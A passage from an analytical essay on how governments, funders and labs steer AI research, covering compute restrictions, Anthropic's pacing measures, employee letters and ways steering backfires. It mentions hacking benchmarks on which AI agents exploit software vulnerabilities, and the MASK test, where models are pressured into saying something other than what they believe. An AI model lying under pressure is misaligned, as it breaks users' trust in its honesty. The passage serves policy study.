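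The data also cover only RL, so they wouldn't show compute that moved to pretraining or customer products. They don't distinguish between problems either. A researcher who couldn't use Astra for mathematics might have continued the same project on a weaker model, in which case the restriction would have slowed the work without changing the choice of problem.

Total RL compute fell sharply in July, when the shutdown covered nearly all training that ran code, but hardly moved in August, when the new restrictions fell mainly on one class of model. The obvious explanation is that researchers could switch to other training in August but not in July, though a sudden shutdown is also more disruptive than a rule that applies to one class of model.

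If substitution is as strong as it looks, a government could slow AI research more by limiting total research compute than by limiting particular models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers such caps to blocking models that reach certain thresholds, and disagrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on this point in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

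A company can also steer its researchers through the order in which it lifts restrictions. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, so for a while those projects could use Astra when many others couldn't. Such early access may be a stronger incentive than any grant.

### Voluntary pacing

Developers can also slow down without being forced to. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei explained the decision in a November 30 essay, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

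He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the length of the delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He says the effect is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Staff can still look for better methods and train existing models further, so the company loses time on only one of the ways it improves models.

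Amodei and Lifland may both be right. Anthropic could lose customers and prestige from a six-week delay even if the delay hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. This probably matters more for problem choice than the delay, because a delay ends on a known date, while people who change teams build up knowledge and tools that keep them there. However, academics often went back to their old topics when a grant ended, and Anthropic could reverse the move in a single meeting.

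The third measure was a waiting period of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law could set the period at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months.

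Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Because the two estimates share a model, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

A repeated two-week wait has a larger effect than a single six-week delay because it applies to each new model. The effect is still limited, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly behind. It also depends on what counts as a new model. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count.

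Critics think these measures are far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that AI will reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't gain that much time.

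Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Trump administration takes a similar view of China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

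Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research needs. If a few extra months were enough, US companies could slow down for that long without giving up their lead over China. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, far longer than that lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

Employees may be one of the stronger influences on what companies do voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few recruits had done this, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and nobody has published data on it. But it fits the evidence that good researchers can choose their employer, and it takes almost no effort to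 try.

Staff can also act together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, argues that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that in early September Anthropic noted that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on pacing, and that the company promised to say more about how it would contribute.

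The delay came two months later. The letter may have helped cause it, but leaders willing to sign were probably already inclined to slow down.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Verification would also matter for which problems companies choose, not only how fast they work, because a company that can't tell whether its rivals have stopped working on something has to assume that they haven't.

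### How steering can go wrong

A published test can make a dangerous ability easier to build. A good test of hacking has an automatic grader, because an attack on software either works or doesn't, so it meets most of the conditions for RL training. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* cites two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. The results gave policymakers a clear warning, but anyone who has the tasks could also use them for training. Test builders can reduce the risk by publishing scores while keeping the tasks private, though this makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

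Safety work can also speed up capabilities. Training models on human feedback began partly as research on making AI do what people want, and it made chatbots much more useful. Better monitoring has a similar effect, since OpenAI could resume paused training once the new controls were in place. Work on monitoring can still be worthwhile, because a company under competitive pressure might have resumed anyway with worse controls. But funders shouldn't assume that a safety grant only slows dangerous work down.

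The same goal can advance both safety and capabilities. One reason OpenAI gives for building an automated researcher is that it could also work on alignment. The argument is partly convincing, but it would justify almost any increase in research ability. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension at Anthropic, where being the leading company helps it influence others but also accelerates the field.

Finally, a company can present general progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined many models' scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of general capability, much as Burnham later did, and checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. Several followed it very closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A company could therefore improve its scores on those safety benchmarks just by training a bigger model.

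For example, a model that knows more answers gets a better Brier score, even if it is no better at recognising when it might be wrong. A direct measure of calibration depended much less on general capability.

The correlations partly reflect release dates, as in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks. A measure that rises with capability can also be worth improving, because people are safer with a model that gives them correct medical information. The criticism matters most in funding decisions, since extra money achieves little if a score will rise anyway.

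MASK was partly an answer to this problem. It first asks a model a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a test can measure honesty separately from accuracy. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A funder can check any proposed safety test the same way, by scoring a dozen existing models on it and seeing whether they rank in the same order as they do on general capability.

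The table compares the instruments. The effect sizes are rough, and the figures for grants and prizes come from studies of academics, who may respond differently from companies.

| Instrument | Best evidence | Likely size of effect | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Myers on NIH funding | Small moves for about $1 million a year per scientist; almost nothing for a frontier developer | Scientists return to old topics when the money ends |
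| Prizes | Jin and colleagues on matched topics | Up to 40% more papers after ten years, and less if committees spot rising topics | Related work by others can lose attention |
| Benchmarks | A few cases, such as ARC and MASK | Small alone, larger when a score triggers a rule | Developers can train on a test of a dangerous ability |
| Restrictions on one model | OpenAI's data for one week | 59% less compute for that model, about 2% less in total | Work moves to other models |
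| A single six-week delay of pretraining | Lifland's modelling | Two to three days | Rivals may catch up |
| A 14-day wait before each new model does capabilities research | Modelling by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock | Two to five weeks if developers keep it up | Companies may improve models in steps too small to count |
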